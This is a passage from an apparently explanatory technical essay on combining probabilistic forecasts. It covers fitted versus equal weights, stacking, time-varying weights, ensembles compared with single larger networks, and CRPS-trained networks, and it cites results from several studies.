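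Krüger's inflation forecasts fail the same test. For the current quarter, the equal-weight pool scored 1.19, worse than the survey's 1.10, because half the gap between the survey's score and the statistical model's was about 0.19, while their disagreement was only about 0.10. The best weight on the model was therefore close to zero, and a forecaster who knew that the survey was better at this horizon would have gained almost nothing by adding the model.

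Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REATS*, report a more extreme case. They combined four small neural forecasters on eight benchmark datasets, including exchange rates and road traffic, and scored the point forecasts by squared error. The members' mean errors ranged from 0.211 to 1.666, with an average of 0.750. A plain average of the forecasts had an error of 0.317, which was less than half the members' average but 50% higher than the best model's error. Four pretrained models were closer in quality, but their plain average also had a higher error than the best of them (0.190 versus 0.175).

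Fixed weights fitted to each dataset's training period reduced these errors to 0.135 for the small models and 0.161 for the pretrained ones. Both results beat the best single model. For the small models, however, picking the best one for each dataset with hindsight would have given an average error of 0.163, and the fitted weights beat that only because of the weather data. On five of the other seven datasets, the best single model was more accurate.

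### When equal weights are best

Equal weights are best when all members are equally accurate and every pair differs by the same expected amount, as with networks that differ only in their random seeds. Two members form only one pair, so they only need to be equally accurate.

Members from different model families rarely meet these conditions exactly, yet fitted weights often fail to beat equal ones. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. The formula for the pool's score explains much of it. Using a weight w instead of the best weight w* raises the pool's expected CRPS by

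d̄(w − w*)².

The score worsens with the square of the error in the weight, so a moderately wrong weight does little harm. With a gap of 0.035 GW between the demand forecasts, equal weights score only 0.002 GW worse than the best weights, which is the most that fitting the weights could gain.

Fitting has its own cost, because the measured gap is noisy. If outcomes are centred between the two demand forecasts, the difference between their daily scores has a standard deviation of about 0.57 GW, which is 16 times the gap. An operator who minimises the pool's CRPS over n past evenings gets the formula for w*, with the measured gap in place of the true one. If the evenings are independent, and if the operator does not restrict the weights to lie between 0 and 1, the fitted weight beats equal weights on average only when

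n > (0.57/0.035)²,

or about 265 evenings. In general, fitting starts to pay when the true gap is larger than the standard error of the measured one. Large gaps are easy to measure, so fitting helps most when the members are very unequal. More members mean more weights to estimate, which raises the cost.

The simulations are consistent with this account. When the forecasters were equally good, weights fitted to 16 cases scored 0.99 and equal weights scored 0.96, but the difference disappeared with 125 cases. Fitting the weights was worthwhile even with 16 cases when one forecaster was 30% better.

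Real forecasters also change in relative quality over time. Krüger fitted weights for the inflation forecasts to the previous 16 quarters. For the current quarter, the fitted pool matched the survey's score of 1.10. For forecasts a year ahead, it scored 1.76, worse than the equal-weight pool's 1.70. A fixed weight of nearly 80% on the survey, the worse forecaster at that horizon, would have scored about the same as the fitted weights. With only about 100 quarters in the test, none of the differences between the pools was statistically significant.

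### Selecting one model

The simplest remedy for a weak member is to use only the model with the best past score. Identifying that model reliably also takes more data than people tend to expect. For the demand forecasts, with a gap of 0.035 GW, an operator who compares scores over 30 independent evenings will pick the weaker forecast 37% of the time. After a year, the chance is still 12%. A wrong choice worsens the score only slightly when the gap is small, but even the right choice gives up the gain from averaging.

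Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, compared selection with 32 other combination methods on 50 datasets. Their eleven models ranged from the seasonal naive forecast to DeepAR and the pretrained Chronos-Bolt. For each of five successive stretches of a series, which they call validation windows, they trained the models on the earlier data and forecast the stretch. They then fitted the combination methods to these forecasts.

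Three kinds of fitted combination did well:

- Greedy ensemble selection adds one model at a time, choosing whichever lowers the validation loss most. It can add the same model repeatedly, and a model's weight is its share of the additions.
- Linear weights minimise the validation loss directly, and some versions use different weights for each quantile level or forecast step.
- Multi-layer stacking fits 14 combination methods to the first four windows, then uses greedy selection on the fifth to combine their outputs. Finally, it refits the 14 methods to all five windows.

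The table gives the quantile loss over nine levels, relative to the loss from taking the median of the models' quantiles. The third column excludes the five strongest models.

| Method | All eleven models | Six weaker models | Extra fitting time, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 second |
| One selected model | 1.001 | 1.058 | 2 seconds |
| Weights based on past scores | 0.963 | 0.994 | 2 seconds |
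| Greedy ensemble selection | 0.952 | 0.990 | 11 seconds |
| Linear weights | 0.947 | 0.978 | 11 seconds |
| Nonlinear model | 1.011 | 1.002 | 27 seconds |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 0.947 | 12 minutes |

Bosch and colleagues conclude that these results contradict the forecast combination puzzle, but fitted weights should help when models are as unequal as their eleven were. The results provide little evidence about networks that differ only in their seeds. The comparison also somewhat favours the linear methods. Each row shows the method in its category with the best average rank on the test data, and there were 18 linear methods but only one way of selecting a single model.

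With all eleven models, multi-layer stacking improved on linear weights by only 0.2% and took about 65 times as long to fit. Its advantage was clearer with the six weaker models. It tended to do badly on the 11 datasets where the combination methods differed widely in accuracy, possibly because one validation window provided too little data for its final step.

The fitting times don't include retraining every model for each validation window, which takes longer. Multi-layer stacking beat the other methods with as few as two windows. Selecting a single model worked best when it used only the latest window, which suggests that older results poorly predicted which model would do well next. The researchers excluded series shorter than eight forecast horizons, so a forecaster with very short histories may have too little data for any of these methods.

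### Weights that vary

A model can predict the median well and the tails poorly, so Fakoor and colleagues compare weights at three levels of detail. With five models and nine quantile levels, one weight per model means five weights, and a separate weight for each model at each level means 45. Their most detailed version lets every quantile of every model contribute to every combined quantile, which takes 405 weights. A neural network can also make the weights depend on the input, so that one model counts for more on cold days, for example. Varying the weights by level can make the combined quantiles cross even if no model's quantiles do, so the researchers penalize crossing during training.

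On 34 regression datasets, the most flexible version did very well overall, especially where the outcome was highly predictable, but it was not the best method on every dataset. Simpler combinations came close when the data were noisy. Noise makes the differences between models harder to measure, as in the two-member example.

Weights can also change after every outcome. Berrisch and Ziel developed an online method for the CRPS that does this and also lets the weights vary across the distribution. Krüger tried a simpler version on daily exchange rates, refitting the weights to the latest 125 days. For the Canadian dollar, this lowered the pool's CRPS from 0.1824 to 0.1807. Predicting each member's score from the members' current disagreement and the widths of their forecasts lowered it to 0.1799. Both were slightly better than the best member's 0.1811. For the yen, the three pools were within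 0.2% of one another, and the best member beat them all.

Das, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Synapse*, adjust the weights at every step of the forecast. Their method combines six pretrained models as follows.

1. Score each model's recent forecasts with the CRPS, and weight the models in inverse proportion to their scores.
2. Draw from each model in proportion to its weight, and pool the draws to get the forecast for the next time step.
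3. Treat the median of this forecast as if it were the observed outcome, and add it to the recent record.
4. Recalculate the weights and move on to the following step.

| Forecast on GIFT-Eval | CRPS relative to seasonal naive |
|---|---|
| Best single model, Moirai 2.0 | 0.516 |
| Quantile averaging, equal weights | 0.523 |
| Median of the quantiles | 0.517 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.507 |
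| Linear pool, changing weights | 0.496 |

Individually, the six models scored from 0.516 to 0.650. With equal weights, quantile averaging scored worse than the best single model and the linear pool scored better, so the choice of method mattered more here than it does when averaging training runs of one network. This may be because the pool keeps a good model's forecast as one component of the mixture, whereas quantile averaging moves every quantile towards those of the poor models.

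Changing the weights improved the pool by another 2%, mostly at medium and long horizons. At short horizons, the method only matched Moirai 2.0. Changing the weights helped most on web and cloud computing data and made forecasts of natural phenomena slightly worse.

The third step gives more weight to models that agree with the combined forecast, whether or not that forecast is right. Das and colleagues acknowledge that this could reduce the weight of a model that is correctly predicting something unusual. Their method also rarely identifies the best model in advance. At 24% of time steps, it gave the highest weight to the model that turned out best, compared with 17% for random guessing.

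Language models can set the weights too. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one with 1.7 billion parameters to read a description of each series and assign weights to the forecasters. Compared with the best fixed weights, this reduced the squared error from 0.135 to 0.108 for the small models and from 0.160 to 0.138 for the pretrained ones. They did not score the forecast distributions, so the effect on the CRPS could differ.

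### One larger network instead of several

Even when all members are equally good, training one larger network with the same computation might work better. Averaging reduces only the training noise, whereas a larger network can also reduce the avoidable error that the members share. The better choice depends on whether the small networks' error comes mainly from noise or from too little capacity.

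Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared an ensemble of four image classifiers with a single, much wider one. The ensemble and the wide network had nearly the same Brier score, the squared error of the class probabilities. Both also tended to improve on a single small network on the same images. Where the small networks disagreed, a larger network usually did better too.

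The researchers also tested whether ensembles are especially good at recognising unfamiliar data. Networks disagree more about unfamiliar images, but each network's own uncertainty also rises. Among images with the same average uncertainty, the networks disagreed by about the same amount whether the images were familiar or not. Similarly, an ensemble was no more accurate on altered images than would be expected of a single network with the same accuracy on ordinary images.

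These comparisons match models by accuracy, so they show that one network can replace an ensemble but not that it needs less compute. Dern and colleagues compared ensembles with single networks that had the same total number of weights and found roughly equal errors. For a simplified model, they also proved a bound on the difference between their predictions, which becomes negligible as each ensemble member gets wider. If the two are equally accurate, an operator can choose on practical grounds. For example, five small networks can train on separate machines, while one large network is simpler to maintain.

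### When more members are the better choice

In several recent studies of language models, ensembles did better than single models when training data were limited. These studies used the log score of the next word rather than the CRPS, but the same reason should apply to both. Once a network has enough capacity to fit the available data closely, enlarging it does little to reduce shared error, while averaging still removes training noise.

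*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes models that train repeatedly on a fixed amount of text. Above a certain size, training two models with 300 million parameters worked better than training one large model. An ensemble of three had a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The best training settings for a single model differed from those for a member of a large ensemble. A member can tolerate more training noise because averaging removes most of it, so tuning each network separately may understate how well an ensemble can perform.

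*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) gives a rule for when to add members. With U tokens of training text, a second member becomes worthwhile at about 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 operations of training compute, and a third at about 3.4 times that amount. Below the first threshold, a larger model or more passes through the data is a better use of compute. For 100 million tokens, that threshold is about 2.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, enough to train a 3.7-billion-parameter model for ten passes at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Doubling the data raises the threshold almost fourfold.

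These constants do not apply to electricity demand, but the pattern suggests that the better choice depends on how much data a forecaster has relative to compute. A utility with a few years of records can easily have more compute than it can put to use in training one model, so adding ensemble members is attractive. A company pretraining on billions of observations may gain more from a larger model.

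Ensembles could still catch up at larger scales. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), the gap in loss between ensembles and single models that used the same total resources generally narrowed as the models grew. The fitted curves predict that ensembles will eventually have lower loss, which requires the gain from averaging to shrink more slowly with size than the gain from enlarging the model. This prediction extrapolates beyond the tested sizes, so it may not hold.

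A study can also favour the ensemble if it stops enlarging the single model too early. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) compares widening one model with training several models on the same data. Widening worked better at low budgets. At high budgets, ensembles beat every single model up to a width of 256, but when the single model could be up to 16 times wider, the widest one beat ensembles of up to 32 members.

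Kayaalp and colleagues trained generalist forecasting networks that allow a rough comparison at equal total size, since each weighted average typically used two or three of them. Averaging networks with 1 million weights gave a higher quantile loss than a single network with 2 million, but averaging networks with 2 million weights gave a lower loss than a single network with 4 million or even 9 million. The comparison matches the compute used to make forecasts but not the compute used for training, because the researchers had to train more networks than each average used.

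*Collective Benefits and Efficiency in Coupled Echo State Networks* (2026) reports a stronger advantage for small recurrent networks whose internal weights are random and fixed. Using more, smaller networks worked better at every computing budget, and 16 networks of 20 units each had the best average performance. These networks exchanged outputs while running, so part of the advantage may come from the exchange, and the result is not a test of independently trained members.

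Running five networks for every forecast can also be too slow, even if training them was practical. Distillation trains one more network to reproduce the ensemble's averaged quantiles, which makes forecasting faster but requires more training. If outcomes follow the ensemble's forecast, the copy's expected CRPS exceeds the ensemble's by the integrated squared difference between their distributions. For five members that differ as much as the two demand forecasts, averaging lowers CRPS by 0.056 GW compared with a single run. A copy would lose that whole gain if its integrated squared difference from the ensemble exceeded 0.056 GW.

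### Training one network directly on the CRPS

A better training objective can also compete with an ensemble. Many neural simulators of fluids and other physical systems give only a point forecast, because they train on squared or absolute error. Diaconu, Cranmer and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Retrofitting of Learned Simulators*, convert such a network into a probabilistic one:

1. Add an input for random noise, which changes the network's internal calculations.
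2. For each training case, run the network several times with different noise to get several forecasts.
3. Compute the fair CRPS of these forecasts, and adjust the weights to lower it.

The fair CRPS rewards forecasts that are close to the outcome and differ from one another, so the network learns how much its forecasts should spread. The researchers compared one converted network with an ensemble of four networks fine-tuned as point forecasters, which took four times as much computation. They tested two architectures, Walrus and Lola, on simulations of shock waves (the Euler data) and of a fluid heated from below (the Rayleigh–Bénard data).

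| Architecture and data | One point forecaster | Four point forecasters | One CRPS-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walrus, Euler | 0.081 | 0.062 | 0.038 |
| Walrus, Rayleigh–Bénard | 0.086 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| Lola, Euler | 0.045 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
| Lola, Rayleigh–Bénard | 0.101 | 0.059 | 0.055 |

The CRPS-trained network had a large advantage on the Euler data but only a small one on the Rayleigh–Bénard data. The Rayleigh–Bénard flow is chaotic, so small differences between the four networks' forecasts probably grew until their spread roughly matched the real uncertainty. On the Euler data, the four forecasts were too close together to reflect the real uncertainty.

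The study's use of the fair CRPS probably makes the ensemble look better than it is. The four Walrus networks give only one forecast each, but the fair CRPS estimates the score of an ensemble of unlimited size. If the networks were individually about as accurate as the single point forecaster, the ordinary CRPS of their four forecasts on the Rayleigh–Bénard data would be about 0.060, not 0.051. The CRPS-trained network isn't limited to four forecasts, because it can produce as many as the user wants.

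Diaconu and colleagues conclude that their gains come mainly from the CRPS objective, not merely from having an ensemble. The comparison supports this for ensembles of point forecasters, whose spread comes only from disagreement among members. It does not show that one CRPS-trained network beats several. Members like DeepAR already forecast a full distribution, so an ensemble of them does not depend on disagreement for its spread.

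*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (Greenbury, Jersakova and colleagues, 2026) compared CRPS-trained networks with flow matching, which generates forecasts by gradually transforming random noise. With the same model size and computing budget, the CRPS-trained networks usually had more accurate interval coverage and produced forecasts much faster. The simulations were deterministic, so nearly all the uncertainty came from the networks' errors. This suggests that a single network can learn to estimate the size of its errors without being compared with other networks.

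Estimating those errors does not remove them. Drawing more forecasts from one CRPS-trained network cannot average out its training noise, because they all share the same weights, but adding separately trained networks can. The weather model FGN uses both methods, pooling four networks that were each trained on the CRPS.
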